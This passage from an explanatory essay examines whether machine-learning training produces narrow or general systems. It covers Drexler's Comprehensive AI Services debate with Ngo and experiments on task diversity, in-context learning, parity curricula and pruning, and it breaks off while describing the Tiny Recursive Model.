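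Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, replied that a network with half its directions free to vary already has a lot of freedom. Those directions may also be combinations of many parameters, in which case nobody can simply delete the unused half. He had some unpublished mathematics suggesting that the solutions with the most freedom have fewer independent features, which would be a kind of simplicity. Vendrov said that a proof of rough equivalence between the two measures would matter a lot to him. Without one, the argument from compactness is a plausible guess about what training prefers. One reason for caution is that Shaw and colleagues failed to get training to find a simple solution, even though the training score favoured it.

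Another difficulty, raised by Leon Lang, is that "ignore most of the constraints" is not a clear instruction, since the planner has to know which constraints it can usefully ignore. It is usually better to start with the calendar, for example, than with the space in the car boot. A system that knows this already understands a good deal about its environment, and Wentworth's argument doesn't explain how hard it is to produce that understanding through training.

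Another commenter, Jacob Cannell, thought it almost a tautology that enough training will find general search, because general search is useful and the space of possible networks contains it. But that space also contains many useful things that gradient descent never reaches.

### General because the score demands it, or by accident

Generality raises the score whenever a system keeps meeting situations it could not have memorised. Thane Ruthenis pointed out in the same discussion that this puts direct pressure on a system to be general, in addition to any preference for compactness, and Wentworth agreed that his argument had left this out. For example, if training uses a million different mazes once each, a system needs a way to find paths, because a stored list of routes won't help with the next maze. Much machine learning is like this, because developers often avoid repeating examples.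 But the pressure extends only to the kinds of tasks used in training, so a system trained only on mazes is under no pressure to learn poker. Experiments that vary the number of training tasks can test how general the resulting systems become.

Training can also return a general system without rewarding generality, if the general solution is smaller or easier to reach. The path-finder trained on a single maze scores no better than the list of turns, and a search would return it only because it is shorter. Step 4 of the argument is therefore too strong as stated.

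Hubinger and colleagues suggest that learning about people could have this effect. People plan, so a system that predicts their behaviour well may need some machinery for reasoning about plans, and it could then use the same machinery to plan for itself. This might apply to any training data that people produce, including text. A commenter tested the idea by swapping in other words. A system that can reason about photosynthesis can't photosynthesise, and even reasoning about arithmetic may use different machinery from doing a sum. Planning is closer to arithmetic than to photosynthesis, since it is a computation and a model of it could in principle run it. But a system might also predict people's choices from surface patterns, without any planning machinery to reuse. (Broad skills can also be stepping stones to a narrow one, which is a separate route to the same result.)

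Generality that arises by accident is less secure than generality a system needs to score well in training. If training continues on the same fixed task, losing abilities the task doesn't use won't lower the score, so changes that help on the task may damage those abilities.

### General systems made of narrow parts

Even if the argument is right and each search returns a narrow system, a large enough collection of narrow systems could still be general. Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services model, presented in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), describes such a collection. In this model, AI development produces services that each perform a bounded task, such as translating text or designing a part. Although no single service is fully general, the collection is general because it includes the service of developing new services.

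He sketches how such a collection could match requests to services. It would represent every task and every service as a list of numbers, or vector, with related ones pointing in similar directions. A common measure of similarity for vectors a and b is

a · b / (|a| |b|)

which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For a task at (3, 4), a service at (4, 3) scores 24/25 = 0.96 and a service at (−4, 3) scores 0, so the request goes to the first. Real vectors have many more numbers, but the lookup is still fast. Drexler cites a method that finds 100 close matches among more than ten million vectors in about a millisecond. If nothing in the collection is close enough, the request passes to a slower service that trains a new system for the task, and if that fails, to still slower ones that do AI research.

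Drexler agrees with much of the argument for narrow systems. He expects strong optimisation for a bounded task to remove any modelling or planning that the task doesn't need, leaving components no spare capacity to plan world domination. He calls generality "a challenge, not a default". He found it hard to imagine what it would mean for one system to generalise across all human knowledge, or what inputs and objective anyone would use to train it.

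He also gives reasons why separate parts should work better. Organic chemistry and financial management have little to do with each other, so different systems can learn them in parallel without losing much. A part trained for many uses can also learn things it wouldn't learn from one application. Children chasing balls are rare on roads and common in playgrounds, so a self-driving car could benefit from a model of human behaviour trained on both. In a translation system from 2017, one component sent fragments of sentences to a few of several thousand small networks, which came to specialise in different aspects of the text during training. These networks learned together inside one system, so the example supports specialised parts but doesn't show that developers should build them as separate services.

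Drexler calls the apparent simplicity of a single general agent an illusion. The agent would need all the same abilities as a set of specialized systems, plus some way of coordinating them.

### Whether one system overtakes many

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, replied in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that services would probably replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before anyone built a single system that could do nearly everything better than people. But he expected the single system to eventually outcompete the services because its internal structure would be more efficient.

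One of Ngo's reasons is that many tasks don't divide neatly. To write his reply, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he wrote. He could not see how to split that work between one service that understands ideas and another that writes essays. He accepts that a general system may have modules, but thinks training will produce better modules, and better connections between them, than people can specify. Even on the simpler tasks of 2019, systems trained as a whole were beating systems with hand-designed stages.

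He also argues that people use most of the same mental faculties for most of what they do. If many services need the same faculties, combining those services should be more efficient. In the parameter example, if each of the 102 services had its own copy of the million-parameter core, the copies would total 102 million parameters, while a single system would need only one million for the core. Drexler can answer that the core could itself be a service that the others call on. That works if the other services can get everything they need from the core through requests and answers. Ngo's experience of writing his reply suggests that sometimes they can't, and the dispute is largely about how often this happens.

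Drexler has kept his view, and his later essay *The Resource Frame* (2025) treats AI as a pool of capabilities that people can shape and combine. Developments since 2019 partly support his view and partly support Ngo's. The language models that moved from chess to poker on written instructions are single systems, and they show that training one network on very mixed material can produce broad abilities, which Drexler doubted. But the chess network that outplays them by a wide margin can only play chess, as he would expect.

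Ngo's remaining objection is that assembling modules for an unfamiliar task requires a coordinator with a broad understanding of the world. He suspects that such a coordinator would be much like the general agent that Drexler thinks nobody needs. Drexler would divide coordination into bounded services as well, but developers today usually use a general language model to choose among specialised tools and combine their results.

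## Experiments on task diversity and general solutions

A network trained on many tasks may find one method that solves them all, or it may store a separate solution for each. Researchers have studied which happens by training small networks on synthetic tasks and varying the *task diversity*, which is how many different tasks the training distribution contains and how much they differ.

Most of these experiments involve *in-context learning*, in which a trained network picks up a new task from examples in its input, without any change to its parameters. For instance, a language model given three English words with their Italian translations, then a fourth English word, may supply the Italian. A network that can do this with tasks it never trained on is general to some degree. In-context learning also allows an unusually clear test, because for some simple tasks mathematicians can write down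 exactly what a memorising network and a general one would each answer.

### Two solutions to one problem

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers to predict a number y from a list of inputs x. Each task has its own hidden list of weights w, and

y = w · x + noise

The main experiment used 8 inputs and gave the network up to 16 examples from the same task. Before training, the researchers drew M lists of weights at random. They trained the network only on the M tasks these lists defined, with new inputs and new noise each time, and then tested it on tasks with newly drawn weights.

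If the M training tasks are the only ones that can ever come up, the best method is to check the examples against each task on the list. It averages the stored weights, and each task counts in proportion to e^(−E/2σ²), where E is the task's total squared error on the examples and σ² is the variance of the noise. This is the memorising solution. If any weights can come up, the best method is ridge regression, which works the weights out from the examples alone. With a single input, its estimate is

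w = Σxy / (Σx² + σ²)

Suppose the training list has only two tasks, with weights 1 and −1, and σ² is 0.25. A network receives two examples, at x = 1 and x = 2, which happen to contain no noise.

| True weight | Memorising solution's estimate | General solution's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (on the list) | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 2 (not on the list) | 1.00 | 1.90 |

The memorising solution stores the training tasks rather than individual examples, so it can handle new examples of those tasks. It is better than the general solution at these tasks but useless for a task that is far from all of them, which makes it a good narrow system. It also has the lowest possible training loss for any number of training tasks, so a search that simply returned the solution with the lowest training loss would always return it.

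### The task diversity threshold

With up to about 64 training tasks, the network behaved like the memorising solution. With more, it began to outperform that solution on new tasks, and with enough training tasks it matched ridge regression.

Raventós and colleagues located the change by giving the network more training examples without adding tasks. The extra training moved the network towards the memorising solution when the number of tasks was below a certain value, called the *task diversity threshold*, and towards the general solution when it was above.

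| Network | Threshold for problems with 8 inputs |
|---|---|
| Small (4 layers) | between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks |
| Base (8 layers) | between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks |

More training doesn't always make a general solution easier to find, and with too few tasks it makes the network narrower. Above the threshold of task diversity, the network converged on the general solution even though the memorising solution had a lower training loss. This is a counterexample to the claim that training produces a general system only if generality raises the score.

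Raventós and colleagues tested whether the network had merely memorised the tasks and blurred them together. They built a blurred version of the memorising solution, using the amount of blur that worked best on new tasks, and the network still did better.

The threshold was roughly 16,000 tasks for problems with 8 inputs, 33,000 with 16 and 66,000 with 32, so it about doubled each time the number of inputs doubled. A memorising network would need roughly enough tasks to cover the space of possible weights before it did well on new ones, and that number grows exponentially with the number of inputs. Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, derived a similar pattern mathematically for a simplified transformer. In the limit of very large problems with long input sequences and plenty of training data, the gap between its errors on new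 and old tasks disappears once there are as many tasks as inputs. That threshold is far lower than the ones in the table. Cagnetta and Christensen (2026), in *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation*, point out that the simplified network can't represent the memorising solution exactly, which may be part of the reason.

The threshold also depended on the design of the search. A stronger penalty on parameter size lowered it, though the resulting networks performed worse. Making the small network deeper or wider raised it, since a bigger network can store a longer list.

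### Similar tasks and different tasks

A training set can contain a huge number of similar tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (Goddard, Smith and colleagues, 2025) separates the number of tasks from how widely they vary. Each task was again a list of weights, here ten, which can be pictured as a direction in ten-dimensional space. The researchers trained networks only on tasks whose directions lay within a chosen angle of a fixed direction, then tested them on directions at every angle from it.

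Networks trained within a small angle did well inside it and badly outside. Once the training angle reached about 120°, networks did about equally well in every direction, including those left out of training. With noise in the data, this happened at about 135°.

In ten dimensions, the directions within 120° of a fixed one make up about 94% of the total, and those within 135° make up more than 99%. The network therefore had to be trained on most of the space before it performed equally well on the rest. But with a 120° limit, the farthest direction outside the training range was still 60° from the nearest possible training task. Networks trained only within 45°, less than 1% of all directions, also had some success outside their range.

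Goddard and colleagues then trained 480 networks, varying the number and range of training tasks. Networks trained on few tasks did well only on those tasks. Networks trained on many tasks from a narrow range could also learn new tasks, but only from that range, so they would look general if tested only on tasks resembling their training set. Only networks trained on many tasks from a wide range could learn every kind of task in the test.

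Specialising also helped when there were few examples. Networks trained on a narrow range of tasks then beat ordinary least squares, a standard general method, on tasks from that range, because they had in effect learned in advance roughly what the answer would be.

Goddard and colleagues found similar changes in nonlinear problems. *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets* (2026) reports that training on more tasks narrowed the performance gap between training tasks and new ones for two types of learner, though one type became less accurate on the training tasks. Diversity can also speed up the search. According to *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026), a model trained on diverse tasks first learns the structure they share, then learns what is distinct about each much faster.

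### Simplicity or speed

Why would training settle on a solution that scores worse? One answer is that it is simpler. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, treat training as a gradual weighing of evidence between the two solutions. After N training steps, the logarithm of the odds in favour of memorising is

γN^(1−α) ΔL − C

ΔL is how much lower the memorising solution's loss is, and C is a penalty for its extra complexity. C grows with the number of tasks because the list gets longer, while the general method stays the same length, as in the parameter-count example. The constants γ and α set how fast evidence builds up.

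Early in training, the penalty dominates and the network uses the general solution. The evidence for memorising keeps growing and can eventually outweigh the penalty. If α is 0.5, γΔL is 1 and C is 100, the odds are even after 10,000 steps. If adding tasks doubles C to 200, reaching even odds takes 40,000 steps, four times as long. In practice, ΔL also shrinks as tasks are added, which further delays the switch to memorising.

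Wurgaft and colleagues tested the formula on regression, on classification, and on guessing the colour of the next ball drawn from an urn. It predicted the networks' outputs very closely, including in conditions they had not used to fit it. They estimated complexity by compressing the code and data for each solution, a stand-in for description length. The formula's success is a little surprising, since description length is often a poor guide to what gradient descent can find. But the formula has three adjustable constants, one of which sets how heavily complexity counts, so the close fit doesn't show that description length itself is what matters. The complexity penalty was also weaker in wider networks, which memorised more.

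In *Differential Learning Kinetics Govern the Transition from Memorization to Generalization*, Nguyen and Reddy (2024) argue instead that the general solution is quicker to learn. They gave each of K made-up items a random label. Every input showed the network 100 labelled items and then repeated one of them without its label. The network could recall the label from training or look it up in the input, but only looking it up works for new items.

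Different parts of the network handle the two methods, and both start learning at the same time. The time to learn the lookup is proportional to the number of items shown, n, and doesn't depend on K. The time to memorise the labels grows as K^0.7. Whichever part finishes first removes most of the error, which leaves the other with little to learn from. The threshold is the value of K at which the two times are equal, so it should grow as n^(1/0.7), or about n^1.43. In the experiments it grew as n^1.41. For inputs of 100 items, the threshold was about 10,000 items, but the memorising part could learn 50,000 when given enough time, so a shortage of capacity can't explain the switch in this network.

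Near the threshold, whether a network learned the lookup depended on chance. Nguyen and Reddy trained about 250 networks on 9,666 items, changing only the random starting point. Most either learned the lookup fairly early or never did.

They also found that learning the general solution depends on an easier intermediate step. In a random selection of 100 labelled items, one label is usually a little more common, and the repeated item is slightly more likely to have that label. The network can therefore improve its predictions slightly by attending to the labels, even before it can do the full lookup. When Nguyen and Reddy made every input contain exactly 50 of each label, the threshold rose greatly and many more networks failed to learn the lookup. The general solution worked just as well as before, but without the intermediate step it was harder for gradient descent to find.

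### Why general solutions fade

In many of these experiments, a network learned the general solution and later lost it. In Nguyen and Reddy's network, the general solution was a lookup, and memorising slowed sharply once the lookup worked but didn't stop. When training also penalised large parameters in the part of the network that did the lookup, those parameters shrank as memorised labels made them less necessary, and the lookup was lost. The network kept the lookup when training didn't include that penalty.

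Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, found that both speed and capacity matter, at different thresholds. Their tasks were Markov chains, which here are random processes that jump between ten states with fixed probabilities. A network can store the table of probabilities for every chain in training, or it can count in the current input how often each state has followed the present one. They found three outcomes:

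- With fewer than about 94 chains, the network memorised them.
- With between 94 and about 7,000, it learned the general method first and later replaced it with memorised chains.
- With more than about 7,000, they expect it to stay general however long training lasts.

To check that learning speed sets the lower threshold, they slowed learning in the general circuit only, and the threshold roughly doubled. When they made memorising easier by giving the network the identity of each chain, the lower threshold rose tenfold. The upper threshold seems to depend on how many chains the network can store and retrieve. In a simplified model, removing one layer from the part that retrieves chains reduced the upper threshold by a factor of ten.

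The figure of 7,000 is an extrapolation, because no finite training run can show that the general method never fades. The time before it faded grew as 1/(7,000 − K)², so being ten times closer to the limit made it last a hundred times longer. Raventós and colleagues trained small networks for four times as long and found the same threshold, with no sign of fading above it. But in the urn experiments by Wurgaft and colleagues, networks drifted slowly towards memorising even with many tasks.

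Cagnetta and Christensen come closest to measuring search difficulty directly. They use the urn problem in the form of documents, where each topic has its own probabilities for the words in a vocabulary of size V. The general solution counts the words so far. If a word has appeared c times among t words, its predicted probability is

(c + 1) / (t + V)

The memorising solution instead stores the probabilities for all D topics and works out which topic the document belongs to. Each solution needs an amount of training text that depends on how many numbers it has to learn. For the general one this is about V², and for the memorising one about DV. With a vocabulary of 64 words, that gives:

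| Number of topics (D) | Numbers to learn, general | Numbers to learn, memorising |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
| 8,192 | 4,096 | 524,288 |

The amount of text needed to find the general solution doesn't depend on the number of topics, but the amount needed to memorise grows in proportion to the number of topics. With many topics, a network therefore learns the general solution first and keeps it for a long stretch of training. The trained transformers changed at close to the predicted amounts of text. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general solution must fade as the training text grows, unless a limit on parameters or training time prevents it. This agrees with Gibson and colleagues, whose upper threshold is such a limit.

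*Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026) analyzes another mathematical model, in which errors on new tasks eventually rose during training with 10 tasks but fell steadily with 100. In all of these settings, a general solution is not inherently easy or hard to find. The same search can find either a general or a narrow solution, depending mostly on the training distribution but also on network size, training length and sometimes luck.

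### From one family of tasks to language

The solutions in these experiments are general only within a family of tasks. A network that has learned ridge regression can handle any list of weights, but it can't predict the next ball drawn from an urn or play chess. The networks are also tiny, and a line or two of mathematics can describe each family of tasks. A general method for one family may need only a few thousand numbers. Nobody knows whether a single method for most human tasks exists, or how many numbers it would need.

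It is also unclear how to count tasks in ordinary text, as Raventós and colleagues acknowledge. A web page might contain a recipe, a sum and an argument about football, and two recipes could count as one task or two. Without a way to count tasks, no one can say whether a language model's training text contains enough of them to pass a threshold.

Researchers can still test whether a language model is using a shallow pattern or doing the task. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on OLMo 3 and Apertus, two families of models whose developers released copies saved throughout training. In one test, the model sees a series of easy sums whose correct answers are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The answer to the last sum breaks the sequence, so a model that continues the pattern gets it wrong. In another, the examples label favorable film reviews as negative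 and unfavorable ones as positive, and the model has to follow the reversed labels.

The models moved erratically from patterns to real solutions. On the sums, the OLMo 3 model with 32 billion parameters scored 81% after 2.17 trillion tokens (pieces of text), 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests stayed stable. Ordinary noise in training is an unlikely cause, because a single training step hardly changed the model's behaviour, and averaging the parameters of five saved copies reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

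Larger models used the general solution more often. The 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 3 stayed near 0% on one letter-counting test throughout training. In the small experiments, extra capacity usually favoured memorising, but even a small network could hold the general method. In language models, by contrast, Wen and colleagues suggest that many shallow and general methods compete for limited capacity, and a bigger model has more room for the general ones.

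The swings had lasting effects. Wen and colleagues gave two saved copies, one that had done well on their tests and one that had done badly, the same further training in mathematics. The first then scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the second scored 29.8%, even though the second had trained on more text beforehand.

They also tried to control the outcome through the training data. Starting from one saved copy of the 32-billion-parameter model, they continued training on text chosen at random, on text that had earlier favoured pattern-matching, or on text that had earlier favoured doing the sums. With random text, the model kept switching between the two behaviours. With either kind of selected text, it settled on the behaviour that text had favoured. This was a small trial on a single test, and they chose the text by its effect, without measuring how many tasks it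 contained.

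## When broad training is needed to learn a narrow skill

Varied training can make a network more general, but it can also be the only practical way to teach a network one particular skill. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, note that the best AI systems for mathematics and coding also contain knowledge of Roman history and cooking. This may be partly for convenience, since one general model can serve many purposes. But the researchers also built a task that no network learned from examples of that task alone, though most networks learned it when their training included some easier tasks.

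### Parity

In a parity task, a network receives a string of 0s and 1s and must output 1 if an odd number of certain bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. The network isn't told which bits matter.

Suppose the answer depends on the third, fifth and eighth bits. A learner that has found only the third and fifth gets half its answers right, no better than tossing a coin, because the missing bit flips the answer half the time. It is like someone trying to open the box of switches without a dial. As Barak, Edelman and colleagues explain in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022), a learner can't tell from its accuracy which of its chosen bits are correct unless the whole set is correct.

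The examples do contain enough information to identify which bits count. If 16 bits out of 64 count, there are about 4.9 × 10¹⁴ possible sets, but each example rules out about half of the wrong ones, so 60 examples are almost always enough. If the answers contain no errors, a program can find the set quickly by treating each example as an equation and solving the equations together. Gradient descent instead learns from averages over examples. For a method limited to slightly noisy averages, the number of averages needed grows roughly as nᵏ, where n is the number of bits and k is how many of them count. Doubling n multiplies this number by 16 if k is 4, and by 65,536 if k is 16.

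Barak and colleagues found that many kinds of network could still learn small parities, of up to four bits out of 30, within 100,000 steps. The error typically stayed near 50% for most of the training and then fell suddenly. The networks were making slow progress that the error didn't show. They weren't guessing at random, because in a million runs none succeeded early by luck.

Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, proved that long parities defeat a standard training method on a simple kind of network. For almost all settings of the weights, the slope that should guide training is tiny, so the weights just wander at random. The average square of the main term in that slope is below

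6e^(−k/4)

For k = 100 this is less than 10⁻¹⁰. For k = 16 it is 0.11, which is too large to support a strong conclusion, so the evidence about parities of that length comes mainly from experiments.

### A parity made of smaller parities

Michaud and colleagues trained networks on compositional multitask sparse parity, a task made up of several parity problems. Each input string begins with control bits that specify which parities to compute. The remaining bits are task bits, and each control bit has its own set of them. If several control bits are on, the answer is the parity of all the task bits in their sets.

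Take three control bits and the nine task bits 1 0 1 1 0 0 0 1 0.

| Control bits | Task bits that count | Their values | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 0 0 | 1st, 4th, 8th | 1, 1, 1 | 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 2nd, 5th, 9th | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 3rd, 6th, 7th | 1, 0, 0 | 1 |
| 1 1 1 | all nine | four 1s, five 0s | 0 |

The first three rows are component tasks and the last is the composite. A network can solve the composite task by counting the 1s across all nine bits, or by taking the parity of the three component answers (1, 0 and 1).

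The main experiment used 64 task bits and four components of four bits each, so the composite was a 16-bit parity. One group of 40 networks trained on equal shares of the four components and the composite. Of these, 27 learned the composite within 2 billion examples, usually in fewer than 200 million. Another 40 networks trained on the composite alone, and none had learned it after 2 billion examples, although they had seen far more composite examples than the networks that succeeded.

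A longer run might have worked, since networks learning a parity can make no visible progress until shortly before they succeed. Even then, the narrow training would have taken at least ten times as long as the typical successful run on the mixture.

The components probably help by splitting the search into smaller ones. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 bits from 64, so each component is much easier to find than the full 16-bit parity. Once the network has the four component answers, it only has to find their parity. Consistent with this explanation, the networks learned the components first.

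If this is right, a network should do better if it has one layer of neurons to compute the component answers and another to combine them. Michaud and colleagues tested this by training networks of different shapes on the full mixture.

| Hidden layers | Parameters | Networks that learned the composite |
|---|---|---|
| Two, with 128 neurons each | 25,602 | 27 of 40 |
| One, with 128 neurons | 9,090 | 19 of 40 |
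| One, with 361 neurons | 25,633 | 16 of 40 |

The two-layer networks also learned much faster, and the third row suggests that their extra parameters weren't the reason. However, nearly half of the single-layer networks learned the composite too, so the components must also help in some other way, perhaps by revealing which 16 of the 64 bits matter.

### Small, cheap to run and hard to find

A network that computes a 16-bit parity can be very small and take very little computation to run. Shoshani and Shamir describe one with a single hidden layer of 17 neurons, or 1,122 parameters for 64 inputs. The networks trained on the composite alone had more than twenty times as many parameters, easily enough to represent such a solution, but gradient descent never found one.

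The argument that training favours narrow systems depends on training being able to find the solution that needs less computation when there is one. Here, training on the narrow task produced no working system, and the training that worked produced a system for five tasks. A narrow system can therefore need less computation to run than a broader one and still be harder to find directly. This doesn't show that general systems are easy to find, because a network that computes five related parities is still narrow by any ordinary standard.

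Broader training also has a price, because every example of another task takes the place of an example of the target. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, give a rough formula for how long a network takes to acquire a skill:

time ∝ κ / p

Here p is the share of examples that need the skill, and κ is how difficult the skill is to learn given what the network can already do. Suppose a composite task has a difficulty of 1,000,000 by itself but only 200 once the network has learned its four components, which have a difficulty of 100 each. Training on the composite alone takes 1,000,000 units of time. If all five tasks get a fifth of the examples each, the components take 500 units and the composite another 1,000, for a total of 1,500. But if the composite had a difficulty of only 300 by itself, training on it alone would take 300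 units, while the mixture would still take 1,500.

Minniti and colleagues also found that the mix of examples affects how a network solves a task. They used a related problem in which each composite combined a component's answer with a new parity. Networks learned the components first when composites were 1.1 times as common as components, but when composites were five times as common, networks learned most of the composites first, apparently without building on the components.

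### Which extra tasks help

The extra tasks have to teach something that the target task needs. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a language model with 1.5 billion parameters a puzzle about a star-shaped network of points. Ten branches, each ten points long, led out from the centre, and the model had to write out the path to a given end point. It was rewarded only for a completely correct path and never produced one, so it had nothing to learn from. Four training methods failed, including three designed for cases where rewards are rare.

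Adding an equal number of puzzles with five branches of five points solved the problem, without any change to the training method. But not every easy puzzle helped:

- With two branches of five points, the model often tried only two branches on the hard puzzles as well.
- With five branches of two points, it learned to look up the answer and showed no sign of searching.

When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in all three kinds of easier puzzle, the model learned the hard one again. A broad mixture is useful here partly because the developer doesn't need to know in advance which easier task will help the model learn the hard one. A model trained only on the five-by-five puzzles still solved about 65% of the hard ones. These results come from one small model and one type of puzzle.

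Other work gives similar results for simple problems. In *Provable Benefit of Curriculum in Transformer Tree-Reasoning Post-Training* (2025), a model needed about a million examples to learn a small parity task directly, but only about 200 with a *curriculum*, a series of lessons that get harder. The order of the lessons may not matter much. *Learning through Internalization* (2026) trained a model on all the stages of a curriculum mixed together, with hints about the length of the answer, and the model still learned to simulate simple machines that change state with each symbol they read.

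The benefit also extends beyond gradient descent. *Limitations of Using Identical Distributions for Training and Testing* (2025) proves that an efficient learner may be able to learn a family of rules from one distribution of examples but not from the test distribution, even if the developer chooses the best learner for each distribution.

### Ordinary text

Michaud and colleagues call their task "fairly contrived". Its components are exact parts of the composite, and the control bits identify which part the network is given. They also note that many narrow models train well on data from their own domain. A self-driving car, for instance, doesn't need to learn from a broad collection of text.

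*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tracked the order in which language models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters learned simple tasks and composites of them. One composite, turning "run" into "RUNNING", combines adding "-ing" with writing in capitals. Models learned the composite no earlier than its components in 54 of 76 cases, before one of them in 19, and before both in three. Models trained on different text learned the tasks in much the same order. These results fit the idea that skills build on each other, but harder tasks would tend to come later even if they didn't. A proper test would be to remove the components from the training text and see whether models still learned the composite.

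Another way to test whether breadth is needed is to train each specialist separately from the start. Seto and colleagues did this for 16 topics, using models with 1.3 billion parameters and a total of 120 to 360 billion training tokens. The separate models did much worse than models that shared the first part of their training. At 125 million parameters, the separate models did better. Neither result is much like the parity experiment. Each separate model gets only a sixteenth of the tokens, so the larger ones may have had too little text.

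*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) gives fairly strong evidence against a general need for breadth. Researchers trained models with 7 billion parameters, each on web text chosen for its similarity to one of ten standard tests. On each test, the model trained on matching text had the best score or nearly equaled it. On the trivia test TriviaQA, that model scored 48.8%, compared with 40.4% for a model trained on text chosen to match all ten tests. The broader model had the best average score, 62.3% compared with 58.7% for the next best.

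Even the narrow models in that experiment were trained on 140 billion tokens, drawn from the tenth of a huge web collection that best matched their test, so they probably learned many basic skills too. The best share of text to keep also grew with the scale of training, from the 3% most similar to the tests at 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to the 30% most similar at 10²³. A developer can also combine focus with breadth. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) reports that mixing a small share of specialised text into general training produced better specialists than saving all the specialised text for the end.

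### When extra tasks do harm

Training on extra tasks can also make a model worse at the one its developer cares about, which is the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues described. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured this in *When Domains Interact*, using a 4-billion-parameter language model trained with rewards for correct answers. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent after different kinds of training.

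| Training | Maths | Science | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each subject alone | 82.8 | 38.3 | 88.1 |
| All three mixed together | 80.4 | 40.0 | 95.4 |
| Logic, then maths, then science | 84.0 | 36.7 | 87.3 |
| Science, then maths, then logic | 78.2 | 27.0 | 63.8 |

Mixing the subjects slightly lowered the maths score but raised the logic score by about seven points. Training on them one after another was riskier. With the worst order, the model scored 24 points lower on logic than a model trained on logic alone, even though logic was the last subject it was trained on.

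Yang and colleagues also trained the model on a single subject and tested it on the others. Logic training improved maths by 24.2 points, almost as much as maths training did (25.7). Maths training improved logic by only 9.0 points, compared with 76.6 from logic training. They attribute this to the model's earlier training, which included a lot of mathematics but few logic puzzles of this kind. If so, the logic training mostly brought out mathematical ability that the model already had. In the parity task, by contrast, the components supply something the network lacks.

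*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) similarly found that training on other subjects improved models at maths, code and science, which are common in pretraining text, but helped little with logic, simulation and questions about tables. Mixed training did at least as well as training on one subject. But in *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), maths training helped with puzzles and often made coding worse.

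The effect depends on the model as well as the tasks. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), the same maths training changed the performance of two models, Qwen3 and Gemma 3, in opposite directions on many other tasks. Developers probably have to train on an extra task to find out whether it helps.

### Cutting a narrow system out of a broad one

If a narrow skill needs broad training, a developer can still train a broad network and then remove the parts the skill doesn't use. Removing parts of a trained network is called *pruning*. Pruning would be easy if every skill had its own neurons.

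Michaud and colleagues tested pruning on small networks that had learned two unrelated composite tasks, each with three components. They removed as many neurons as they could without losing the first composite task, starting with those that mattered least to it. In many networks, a little retraining then brought back some of the second task, because the two skills shared neurons. How much they shared depended on the network's random starting point.

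Training with an extra penalty before pruning worked better. For each neuron g with weights θᵢ, the penalty takes the square root of the sum of the squared weights, then adds up the results:

R = Σ_g √(Σᵢ θᵢ²)

One neuron with weights 3 and 4 adds 5 to the penalty, but splitting those weights between two neurons adds 3 + 4 = 7. The network can therefore lower its penalty by concentrating its weights in fewer neurons. After this training on the first composite, Michaud and colleagues could remove more neurons, and they couldn't bring back the second composite.

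They then compared pruning with training a small network from scratch and with *distillation*, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. The first task was recognising even digits in a standard set of handwritten numbers. The large network had two hidden layers of 1,200 neurons and was 98.7% accurate, and the small networks had to reach 97%. Pruning needed fewer examples than the other methods to produce a network of a given size, and it was the only method that reliably reached 97% with fewer than 25 hidden neurons.

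For language models, the narrow task was predicting Python code. Michaud and colleagues pruned Llama-3.2-1B, a general model with about a billion parameters, then trained the pruned model on Python code. To predict Python equally well, the pruned models needed much less data than models of the same size that were trained from scratch or distilled from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. But this comparison leaves out the data used to train the original Llama models, so it measures only how hard it is to narrow an existing general model, which is one part of the search.

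After enough retraining, models that had lost random parts did about as well as models that had lost the parts with the lowest estimated importance for Python. This could mean that Python ability is spread throughout the model, or that the estimates were poor. Their correlation with the measured effect of removal was 0.80 on a logarithmic scale for neurons, but only 0.05 for the other parts, which carry information between layers. However, Han and colleagues found that different domains rely on largely different neurons in bigger models.

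Michaud and colleagues tested the pruned digit and Python models only on their own tasks, so these models were smaller but not necessarily narrower. It is also unclear how far pruning can go. If a general model is good at Python because it has learned many separate routines, a developer can keep the ones for Python and discard the rest. But if it uses a single method for everything, a narrow model may need nearly all of that method to match it at Python.

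## Specialists trained from scratch

Some specialists start from random parameters instead of being pruned from a general model, and they train only on their own task. Some of these have beaten general models tens of thousands of times their size, though a few of those leads lasted less than a year.

### A network that revises its answer

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems. In the first two versions, each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids. An unstated rule, such as "fill in every closed shape", turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and the solver has to apply the same rule to a new grid.

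In October 2025, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM, which has 7 million parameters in two layers. The network works with the puzzle grid x, its current answer y and a set of working notes z, all stored as lists of numbers. It goes through these steps:

1. Update z six times, each time using x, y and the previous z.
2. Update y once, using y and the new z.
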